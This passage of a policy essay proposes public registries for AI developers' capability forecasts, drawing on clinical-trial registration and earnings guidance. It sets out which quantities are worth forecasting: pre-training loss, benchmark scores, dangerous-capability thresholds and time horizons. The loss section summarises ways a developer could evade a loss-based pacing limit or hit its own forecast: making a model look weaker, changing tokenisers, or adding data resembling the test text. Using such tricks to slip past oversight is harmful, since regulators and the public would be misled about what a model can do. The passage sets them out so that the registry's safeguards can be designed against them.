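The 87% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes trials with only a single missing secondary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues made no judgement about motives, and their data can't show whether the changes made treatments look better. Without unregistered trials for comparison, the data also can't show whether registration had reduced switching. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, where 31% of trials in the median study had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies give some idea of the direction of the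 changes. They checked the effect on significance and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The journals' response matters more for a registry that relies on reputation. The team sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and they published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none. Some editors seemed to misunderstand the standard they had endorsed, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. So the journals had required trials to be registered but had not enforced agreement between the registry entry and the published report.

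The registry did make the checking possible. Each trial took one to seven hours to assess, and the team knows of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it recorded. An AI developer would make so few forecasts that an outsider could check them in a few days a year. But someone has to do the checking and be able to publish the results without the developer's consent.

### Missing results

A sponsor can also register a trial and never post the results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only about 41% of trials due to report under the US law did so by the deadline. A legal deadline was not enough to get most trials reported on time, though the rate might have been even lower without one.

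Trials not covered by the US law give a rough idea of that lower rate. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 overdue trials without results in the US registry, about 90% of those due under international good practice. The US law covered only four of the 1,468. The comparison is loose, since these universities had little reason to post results in a foreign registry and may well have published them elsewhere.

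Researchers seem to publish eventually in the places they care about. Of the 1,091 trials in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025), 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had results reported somewhere within five years of completion. Only 64% were prospectively registered, even though all the trials finished long after the journals' rule took effect.

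Results reported in two places don't always agree. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the registry entries of late-stage trials with their publications in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. An AI developer would create the same problem by reporting one score in a registry and another in a launch post, and could easily do so in good faith by using a different harness for each.

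*How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) called for routine audit and for holding individuals accountable. For a capability registry, the equivalent would be a public list of forecasts whose results are overdue. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad score by never entering the outcome.

### Companies that forecast their own earnings

Trial researchers register what they will measure but seldom stake their reputation on a predicted number, as company managers do when they issue earnings guidance. Guidance tells investors what profit a company expects to make, usually per share and for the next quarter or year. It is voluntary in the United States. The company later publishes its actual profit on a known date in an earnings report, which is audited if it covers the full year.

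Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, studied 955 annual forecasts that 600 US companies made between 1996 and 2000. They measured the error as the forecast minus the reported earnings per share, divided by the share price, so a positive error means the manager was too optimistic. They used only forecasts with a number or a range, which excluded statements that can't be scored, such as a manager saying that the company is "bullish about earnings this year".

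Rogers and Stocken wanted to know whether managers bias their forecasts more when they are less likely to get caught. When a company's earnings are hard to predict, an honest mistake looks much like a deliberate exaggeration. They built an index of this difficulty from five measures, including how much outside analysts disagreed and how far off analysts had been in the past. They then tested whether two kinds of company with a reason to mislead behaved differently when their earnings were harder to predict.

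When earnings were hard to predict, managers of financially distressed companies issued more optimistic forecasts than managers of healthy ones. They have reason to sound hopeful, since investors may otherwise replace them. Forecasts were more pessimistic in industries with a few dominant firms, where companies have reason to sound gloomy because high expected profits attract new competitors. This pattern fits strategic bias much better than incompetence, which would not explain why the two groups' forecasts were skewed in opposite directions. The evidence is still correlational, and Rogers and Stocken had to infer the motives from the type of company.

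An AI developer that is raising money has a reason to forecast high scores in coding or research. Developers also have a reason to forecast that their models will stay below dangerous-capability thresholds, because crossing one brings expensive safeguards. If developers behave like the managers in this study, their forecasts will be most biased for capabilities that are hard to measure and hard to predict, as dangerous capabilities often are.

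Investors detected some of the bias. When a manager forecast better earnings than analysts expected, the share price rose less if the circumstances suggested exaggeration. When a manager forecast worse earnings, investors initially took the news at face value, although Rogers and Stocken found no sign that such forecasts were less biased. Over the next 30 trading days, the share price moved in the direction that would correct for the bias. In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, Stocken advises investors to be equally suspicious of both kinds of forecast. Readers of a capability registry might make a similar mistake with modest forecasts, because predicting a weak model seems to go against a developer's interest even though it can spare the developer some scrutiny.

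### Whether a record earns belief

For reputation to work as a sanction, past accuracy has to affect how people treat the next forecast. Researchers have studied whether it does for decades, including Hutton and Stocken (2021) in *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts*. Earlier findings summarised by Rogers and Stocken suggest that it partly does. In one experiment, a manager's past accuracy affected how confident people were in their own judgement of the company's earnings. In market data, analysts responded more to good news from managers whose earlier forecasts had been useful, but made no such distinction for bad news.

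A good record therefore seems to make a forecaster more credible mainly when the audience is already sceptical. That is mildly encouraging for a registry, since a developer's claims about its own future models invite scepticism. However, these audiences had money at stake and could look up the outcome in a standard form, while journalists and officials reading about an AI benchmark have neither advantage.

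Past errors were less useful for predicting new ones. Rogers and Stocken expected companies that had made overly optimistic forecasts to do so again, but found only a weak link that could easily be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that 62% of the companies gave an annual forecast in only one of the five years. Even in finance, an individual forecaster's record can be too short to be very informative.

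Managers can also protect their record by adjusting the outcome. Rogers and Stocken cite evidence that some managers use their discretion in accounting to bring reported earnings into line with an earlier forecast. They can do this even though their accounts are audited, and a developer that runs its own tests has far more freedom. It can give the model more time or better tools, or choose which version to test.

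### Firms that stop forecasting

Managers can also stop giving guidance. In *To Guide or Not to Guide*, Houston, Lev and Tucker found that US companies stopped quarterly guidance mainly because of poor performance, including falling earnings and missing analysts' forecasts. Companies tend to say they stopped because guidance makes managers focus on the short term, but those that stopped did not noticeably increase their long-term investment. They also gave less of other information about the future, though one might have expected them to give more.

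*Is silence golden* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) distinguishes companies that announce they are stopping earnings guidance from those that stop without an announcement. Both groups had performed worse beforehand than companies that continued, and both operated in less predictable conditions. An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues examined 96 companies that announced they were ending quarterly guidance between 2000 and 2006. Their shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement. Investors may have been partly penalizing the companies for being less open. They may also have guessed, often correctly, that a company that stops forecasting has bad news coming.

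Neither study shows that a missed forecast by itself makes a company stop issuing guidance. Poor results cause misses and also leave managers with less good news to report, so the effect of the miss is hard to separate from the effect of the results. Either cause would affect a voluntary registry similarly. The developers still forecasting would increasingly be those with good news, and their average record would make the industry look better than it is.

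An article from New York University's Stern School of Business reports that a company was more likely to stop giving earnings guidance if a larger share of its industry gave none. There are only a few leading AI developers, so the share not registering forecasts would rise a great deal if one stopped.

Forecasters sometimes have good reason to go silent. *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021) distinguishes companies that stop forecasting from those that withdraw a forecast already made, as many did when Covid-19 made their plans worthless. A company that withdraws guidance may resume it once conditions settle. An AI developer that loses half its chips during a training run would have as good a reason to withdraw its forecast, provided that it does so before it knows the result.

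### A registered plan is not a registered forecast

Trial registration and earnings guidance commit people to different things, but discussions of "pre-registration" in AI tend to conflate them. Researchers who register a trial state what they will measure. They may also state a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces deaths, but the registry does not score them on it. Trial planners assume an effect size when deciding how many patients to recruit, but nobody keeps a public tally of how wrong those assumptions were. According to *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022), researchers who register predictions generally give only a direction, and sometimes a relative size.

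*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a registration template for machine learning researchers who train a model to predict something from data. Before training, the researcher fills in a form stating the question, what the model will predict, which data it will use, how to measure success and which simpler methods to compare it with. After training, but before looking at the final test data, the researcher fills in a second form describing the finished model and any departures from the plan.

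This template can remove a lot of freedom. In one example from Hofman and colleagues, researchers predicted how often people would share a social media post. The model was right almost 100% of the time about whether a post would get at least ten shares, mainly because very few posts do, but it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. The data and the type of model were the same in both cases, and a researcher could have published either as the main result.

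Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the forms to predict depression among teenagers. Several wrote down a range of options, for example for the measure of success, and had to be reminded to commit to one. Afterwards, three of the six said they would respond to a disappointing test result in ways that would have spoiled the test, such as adjusting the model and testing it again. All but one saw some value in the procedure. A study of six students in 90-minute sessions, with researchers watching, can't show whether registration improves published work, but it does show that people who have just had registration explained to them may still misunderstand it.

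The template has no field for the score the researcher expects, so someone could follow it exactly and still be surprised by the result. An AI developer registering a plan would write "we will test the model on this benchmark, with these tools, and publish the score", and one registering a forecast would add "and we expect between 60% and 75%". The plan addresses selective reporting, which is the problem in the trial evidence. The forecast lets outsiders judge how well the developer understands its own methods, but only if the plan is registered too. Otherwise the developer could choose test conditions later that put the score between 60% and 75%.

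A developer could also register only its testing plan, without a forecast. This would give less warning, but it would embarrass the developer less and still stop it from advertising only its three best benchmarks out of thirty.

Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the template, has strong reservations about treating registration as proof of quality. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, she points out that people could lie about what they had already tried, and calls pre-registration "still an honor system". This is a serious weakness for a commercial developer, which could train several versions of a model privately, score them, and then "forecast" the result of the official one.

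### How far the comparison carries

| | Clinical trials | Earnings guidance | Capability forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse those that don't take part | Medical journals | Nobody | Nobody at present |
| Comparable cases | Thousands of trials a year | Thousands of listed companies | A few large training runs a year |
| What the entry commits to | What to measure and how | A number or range | A number, range or probability |
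| Who measures the outcome | The researchers running the trial | The company, with an auditor for annual results | Usually the developer |
| When the outcome is due | A fixed period after the last measurement | A known reporting date | Whenever the developer finishes and tests the model |

The biggest difference from medicine is that AI developers don't need journals to reach their audience. A drug company needs respectable publication to persuade doctors, but an AI developer can release a model with a blog post and let customers try it. A large customer or a benchmark operator could enforce registration, as journals do, by refusing to deal with unregistered models. Without such enforcement, the success of the journals' rule is weak evidence of what developers would do voluntarily. Hofman and colleagues note that a time stamp alone needs no gatekeeper, and they suggest saving the forms in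 the project's code repository. Marin already records its experiments in a similar way.

Trials also follow a fixed protocol. Doctors sometimes amend it, but they don't normally change the drug halfway through. Engineers on a large training run may change the data, hardware or recipe when something goes wrong, as Marin's did during its 32-billion-parameter run. They also make choices in post-training that they may not have considered when they made the forecast. A mismatch between the registry entry and the outcome is therefore weaker evidence of misconduct than it would be in a trial.

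The small number of runs makes effects hard to detect. Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 trials and couldn't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes. Rogers and Stocken could find bias because they pooled 600 companies, most of which had given few forecasts. A study of AI developers would have to pool perhaps half a dozen companies whose models and tests change every year, so it might take a very long time to prove that a registry had made developers more honest.

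Earnings guidance is the better guide to developers' incentives, since the managers who issue it also have investors, competitors and some control over the outcome. Rogers and Stocken also describe a model by Stocken in which a manager who repeatedly talks to investors will almost always report honestly if the manager is patient, investors judge the record over a long enough period, and the later earnings report is informative enough to check the forecast against. Developers could meet the last condition by letting outsiders run the tests. A long record is harder to build, since a developer that trains two large models a year would need five years to accumulate ten results.

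## Which quantities should a developer forecast?

Companies that issue earnings guidance mostly forecast profit per share, which investors know how to use. AI developers have no standard quantity to forecast. They could register a model's loss, its benchmark scores, its chance of crossing a dangerous-capability threshold, or some measure of how quickly AI is taking on longer and harder work. A quantity is worth registering if the developer can forecast it better than a simple guess, outsiders can check the result, and someone outside the company needs to know it. None of the four does well on all three criteria.

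### Loss

Loss is the easiest of the four to forecast. Training directly reduces a model's loss, so developers are forecasting the same quantity they are optimizing. Loss is also an average over many tokens, so luck on individual tokens mostly cancels out. Even a tiny model has a measurable loss, though it may fail every question on a hard benchmark, so the developer can fit a curve to the losses from small runs. Marin's forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss this way, and OpenAI reported high accuracy for GPT-4.

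The best public loss figures come from Pachocki's essay of November 2026, which proposes loss as a common measure for the industry. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Within about a week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, added a figure for the company's MAI-2 Base on the same text.

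| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | None stated |
| An OpenAI model that Pachocki doesn't name | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | "Transformative", but of unknown kind |

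The percentages are e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, and it then began to get solutions one after another. Nobody could have guessed this from a rise in the typical probability from 40% to 47%. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the jump in mathematics the lower loss explains, since nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period.

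A registered loss forecast could still have warned outsiders that pre-training progress was speeding up again. The loss on OpenAI's graph was flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have expected another flat year. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, so it presumably had some idea an improvement was coming.

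The graph plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the disclosure but would also like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods, or fit their own scaling law to compare with OpenAI's next forecast.

Precision matters here because Pachocki expects new abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, which is only about 3% wide. A developer with the 4% error that Choshen and colleagues found typical couldn't predict whether its model would land in that window, but one with Marin's accuracy could.

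OpenAI lists four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out progress made after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. And nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because some of the text is unpredictable. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the removable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a twentieth if the floor is 0.30.

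Loss per token is hard to compare across models partly because developers use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 bytes equally well, each with a total error of 250. If one developer's tokeniser cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200, the losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. The second model looks 25% worse, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a measure that corrects for such differences. Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which converts the total error from natural-log units to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes, giving 0.36 for both models.

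Microsoft's 0.819 needs no correction for tokeniser differences because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokeniser. OpenAI's own series may need one because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph doesn't adjust for this change. If the newer tokeniser cuts code into fewer pieces, the later models are better than they look, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 is due to the tokeniser change. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

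Outsiders can't settle any of these questions because they don't have the text. In October 2026 Suleyman told Microsoft staff that the company had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. He was relying on private tests. In November he described the 0.819 model as only "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If he meant the same model both times, publishing a number made him more careful, but the public still has to rely on the two companies' claims.

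Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text for all the leading developers. They worry more that a developer could evade the limit by making its model look worse than it is. For example, an extremely capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one. They expect people to notice a trick this crude, but they are less sure about a developer that changes its tokeniser, trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or adds data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden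 abilities.

A developer in a registry faces a different temptation, because it wants to hit its forecast. If a run is going badly, it could add training data that resembles the test text. An auditor would also have to check for this, but most of it would be prevented if someone else held the test text under seal.

Even when two loss figures are honestly reported and comparable, the model with the lower loss isn't always more accurate, because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this mathematically. For example, a model that chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%, has a loss of 0.69. A model that is right only 80% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 80% has a lower loss of 0.50.

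The larger gap in loss forecasts is that they don't capture gains from post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

### Benchmark scores

A model's benchmark score is more useful to customers and officials than its loss, because the score at least concerns something the model does. But developers find benchmark scores harder to forecast, partly because of how tests convert the model's probabilities into scores.

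Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The probability of the right answer tends to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, and Meta's forecast relied on this. Scores are harder to predict because a model gets the mark only if no wrong answer has a higher probability, and the way it divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers can shift unpredictably as models grow.

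Here is an invented question on which three models of increasing size give these probabilities (the rest goes to text that isn't among the options):

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong answer B | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Wrong answer C | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong answer D | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss on the right answer | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
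| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily from the small model to the large one, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Perhaps the medium model has learned a common misconception that the large one has learned to reject. Many of these reversals cancel out over thousands of questions, but not if a lot of the questions involve the same misconception. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step from raw probability to final score weakened the relationship with computing power. To forecast the score well, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of particular wrong answers.

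In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used a "ladder" of small models to predict the scores of two much larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the computing power that went into the larger models. Like Meta, they first predicted the loss on the correct answers and then converted it into a score. On four multiple-choice tests, their predictions for both large models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. On another four, the average error was 6.9 points, and these were often tests on which the score itself was noisy. An error of two points would satisfy most users of a registry, but an error of seven could easily exceed the whole improvement from one model to the next.

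Both papers dealt with pre-trained models answering multiple-choice questions, which is close to the easiest case to forecast. Newer benchmarks often ask a finished model to complete a long task with tools, such as repairing software. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of such tasks. At 97% it completes 54%, and at 99% it completes 82%. An error of two points in the forecast of single-step reliability could therefore produce an error of nearly 30 points in the forecast score. Real models can often notice a mistake and go back, which reduces this effect, but then the developer has to forecast how well the model will recover.

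The developer could register a wide range before pre-training, to allow for post-training it hasn't planned yet, and a narrower range after pre-training. The first would be a forecast of the whole project, including methods the developer hasn't invented yet, and the second would be mainly a forecast of post-training.

Outsiders can check a benchmark forecast more easily than a loss forecast, provided that the questions are available and the developer sells access to the model. They need the same harness, and a test that leaves the model more room to improve than ARC Challenge left Llama 3. Pachocki points out that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. (Some benchmarks also change or disappear before the result is due.)

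A developer could instead forecast the average probability that the model assigns to correct answers, which changes more smoothly. But companies often don't reveal these probabilities to customers, so outsiders couldn't check the result.

### Skills that appear suddenly

Benchmark forecasts are hardest for skills that small models don't have at all. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports some success in forecasting one such skill in experiments on very small models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Howe ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card.

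The skill is induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Mr Dursley" has occurred once, the model should predict "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. Researchers already knew that a simpler mechanism forms first, a part of the network that attends to the previous token. Howe used this precursor as an early warning of induction.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, differing only in their random starting state. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order of the alarms across models almost perfectly matched the order in which induction appeared. A rule based on the training loss matched that order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when induction was already emerging.

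Howe then fixed the rule that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule held in all 10 runs of a wider model it had never been tried on, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new language. Since Howe intended the range to be right 90% of the time, these results are about as good as they could be, although 10 out of 10 is also compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, for instance because their training text contained no repetition. The alarm did not go off for any of them in these first tests.

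The rule failed when Howe tried to break it. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful on its own, the alarm went off in all 10 models that couldn't learn induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early sign of the skill in the model's behaviour. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the skill, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the skill would appear. Howe replaced it with a ratio, with the skill appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, and this held in all 5 new runs.

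A large developer can't yet use the method to register forecasts. Howe knew which precursor to look for, but nobody knows the precursors of most of the abilities that worry people. Howe could also train dozens of models, some deliberately impaired, while a developer trains its largest model once. The warning comes during training, too late to inform the decision to start. And Howe kept the registered predictions in the project's own public code repository rather than with a third party. But the experiment makes it less plausible that sudden skills are unpredictable in principle. For now, a developer that wants to register something about them before training has to state a probability.

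### Dangerous-capability levels

Governments and security teams have the clearest need for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, but developers have the least evidence on which to base them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example of what outsiders currently get.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels for cyberattack, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The policy requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release, so the company needs to know early whether a model will reach that level.

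On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level. On 1 September it said that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing Astra. The first statement gave the public almost four weeks' notice, but OpenAI made it when the model already existed and gave no probability. OpenAI could have said the same thing whether it thought the probability was 3% or 70%, and nobody could have counted the statement as a mistake if Astra had fallen short.

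Suppose that OpenAI had instead registered a probability before training. If the figure had been 5%, outsiders would have learned afterwards that the model had surprised its developers, and that they should allow a wider margin of safety next time. If it had been 60%, outsiders would have had reason to ask whether safeguards for the Critical level would be ready by the end of training. A single event can't prove either figure wrong, but this one would have been strong evidence against the 5%. OpenAI could also have updated the figure, say from 20% before pre-training to 45% after it and 80% after the first tests, so that outsiders could see when it learned what the model could do.

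Other people can also act on a probability. If a cyber agency can spend £2 million on preparations that would prevent £20 million of damage once a Critical model exists, it should spend the money when the chance of such a model is above 10%. An official who reads "cannot rule out" can't tell whether OpenAI thinks the chance is above or below 10%.

Such a forecast is harder to score fairly than a loss forecast, because whether a model has crossed the threshold is partly a matter of judgement ("many" systems, "well-defended" targets), and the developer is usually the judge. A company that had forecast a 10% chance of crossing it would have a reason to decide that its model had narrowly missed. Outside testers could make that decision instead, or at least publish their disagreement. They would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because the threshold concerns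 what the model can do, and refusals in the customer version may hide that.

A high forecast may also lead the developer to shrink the training run or change the training data, which makes the forecast event less likely. The forecast should therefore apply only to the run as planned, and lapse if the developer changes the plan because of it. Otherwise, a registry could count the forecast as a miss and penalise the developer for acting on its own warning.

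### Pace measures

The last group of candidates concerns the speed of AI progress more than any one model. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the people took. If the curve passes through 50% at tasks that took people two hours, the model has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

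Time horizons tend to grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so a forecaster can extrapolate them, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3. A developer could reasonably register a range for its next model, but it would have to be wide.

METR, an outside organisation, makes the measurement, which is a big advantage over loss. But somebody has to find tasks long enough for the model to fail. Once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks in the collection, the curve no longer shows the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. Adding tasks that take a skilled person several weeks is expensive if METR pays people to do them, and the alternative is to rely on rough estimates of the time.

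The other measure is the share of a developer's own research that AI carries out. Outsiders have good reason to want it, since AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time they have to prepare. But the number depends on what is counted. In the same month, AI might write 90% of a company's code, run half of its experiments and choose 5% of its research questions. Only the company can see the records, and a forecast of "40% by next summer" could come true because the definition changed.

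Pachocki also objects that talk of AI augmenting and replacing researchers overlooks work on better pre-training methods. Simple ideas in this area have a history of going unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI might find many of them as soon as 2027. A few such ideas might make up a tiny share of a company's research work and still matter more than the rest. They would show up as a sudden fall in loss, which makes loss more useful as a measure of pace than of ability.

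### A minimum set

| Quantity | Can the developer forecast it? | Can outsiders check it? | Who outside needs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Well, if it keeps to its recipe | Only with a shared test text | Researchers and those tracking the pace of progress |
| Benchmark scores | Within a few points on some tests, poorly on others | Yes, with access to the model and the same harness | Customers, employers, governments |
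| Dangerous-capability levels | Only as a probability | Partly, if testers get a version without refusals | Governments and security teams |
| Time horizon | Roughly, from the trend | Yes, while there are tasks long enough | Employers, governments |
| Share of research automated | Unclear | No, without an auditor inside the company | Governments, rival developers |

A developer should register forecasts of at least three quantities before a large run. The first is the final pre-training loss, with a range, measured in bits per byte on text that a third party holds. This forecast tests the developer's forecasting method. A developer that misses by a wide margin has misunderstood something basic about its own run, and its other forecasts deserve less confidence. Loss is so predictable that a miss is informative after a single model, while the other forecasts may take years to judge.

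The developer should also register ranges for a few benchmark scores, perhaps three to five, that outsiders can measure on the finished model. These forecasts are for people who have to plan around what the model will do. At least one benchmark should involve a long task with tools, and the previous model's score on each should leave plenty of room for improvement. Time horizon would be a good choice while METR can still measure it. With only one or two benchmarks, the developer could pick those it expects to be easy to predict, and with thirty it might not think hard about any of them.

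Finally, for every dangerous-capability threshold in its own policy that the model hasn't already crossed, the developer should state the probability that the planned model will cross it before release. Of the three forecasts, this is the one that gives a warning. It will also be the least accurate and the slowest to score, since a company with four thresholds and two large models a year would produce at most eight results annually. But the developer would need to report only a few numbers, which Belfield's argument implies it should already have.

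The minimum set should exclude the share of research that is automated until developers agree on a definition and let an auditor apply it. A company can still publish the figure, but a registry shouldn't give the company credit for forecasting something that no one else can measure.

A developer that publishes only one of the three forecasts will probably choose the loss, because it is the least embarrassing to get wrong and the hardest for journalists to interpret. The threshold probabilities would be more useful to everyone else.

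## What must an entry say, and who should hold it?

A developer that registers only "between 60% and 75% on this benchmark" has left out most of what a judge will need. In 2026, testers measured the same model on the same benchmark and got results so far apart that one forecast could have been judged right or wrong depending on whose result was used. An entry has to specify how the forecast will be judged before anyone knows which method would favor the developer.

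### The run

The first field identifies the training run. Companies choose product names late, so the developer should give the run a code and name the earlier model it builds on. It should also state the planned training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models in his sample, including every one released in 2026. Without that figure, readers could mistake gains from a longer run than planned for gains from a better method. A range such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 operations would be enough and would reveal less to competitors than an exact figure.

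For loss, the developer can register its whole fitted curve as well as the forecast for the planned run. The judge can then use the forecast for the run's actual size. With the invented curve L = 0.6 + 0.4 × C^-0.05, where C is the fraction of the planned computing power used, the forecast is 1.000 for the full run and about 1.014 for a run that stops at half the computing power.

Developers also change, merge and cancel runs. If the engineers change the recipe partway through, as Marin's did, the developer can add an amended forecast, but the judge should still score the original. If the developer merges two runs into one model, the judge scores both entries on that model. Cancelled runs are harder to handle, because a developer could cancel a run to hide a wrong forecast. The entry should lapse only if the run stops before about a third of the way through. After that, partial results usually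 predict the final loss well enough for the judge to score the entry.

### The quantity and the evidence behind it

The next fields record the quantity being forecast and the probability of each outcome. Marin's forecast of 2.252 was a single number with no margin. Three numbers are much more useful. For a benchmark score, a developer might forecast a 10% chance of a result below 58%, a 50% chance of one below 67% and a 90% chance of one below 74%. For a yes-or-no event, such as crossing a dangerous-capability threshold, one probability is enough.

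Costa, who audited public evidence up to 12 August 2026, argues that a milestone can be well defined and still lack the data needed to predict it. For example, everyone might agree on what counts as a time horizon of 100 hours, but a forecaster who wants to relate time horizon to computing power needs models for which both are public, and Costa found only seven such models among 62.

The test also changes. METR has revised its collection of tasks, and Costa compared the seven models that have results on both versions. When the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew about 2.3-fold on the new one. Someone who correctly predicted eightfold growth on the old tasks would therefore see about twelvefold growth on the new ones (plausible range 8 to 18). The forecast would look badly wrong only because the test had changed.

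Costa's audit is a single-author preprint based on a hand-picked sample, and he acknowledges that developers' private records may be much fuller, but it still gives a reason to add a field for evidence. Costa wants every dated forecast to include an exact target, the benchmark version, the test conditions, the data behind the trend, an account of how independent the sources are, and a fixed procedure for checking the method against past results. The last is the most useful for a registry. A developer should say how well its method would have predicted the capabilities of its previous two or three models, and readers should treat the forecast as a guess if it can't.

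### The harness and the marking

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

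Even within one harness, scores depend heavily on the amount of reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. A developer that could choose the harness and the effort after making its forecast could match almost any score it had predicted.

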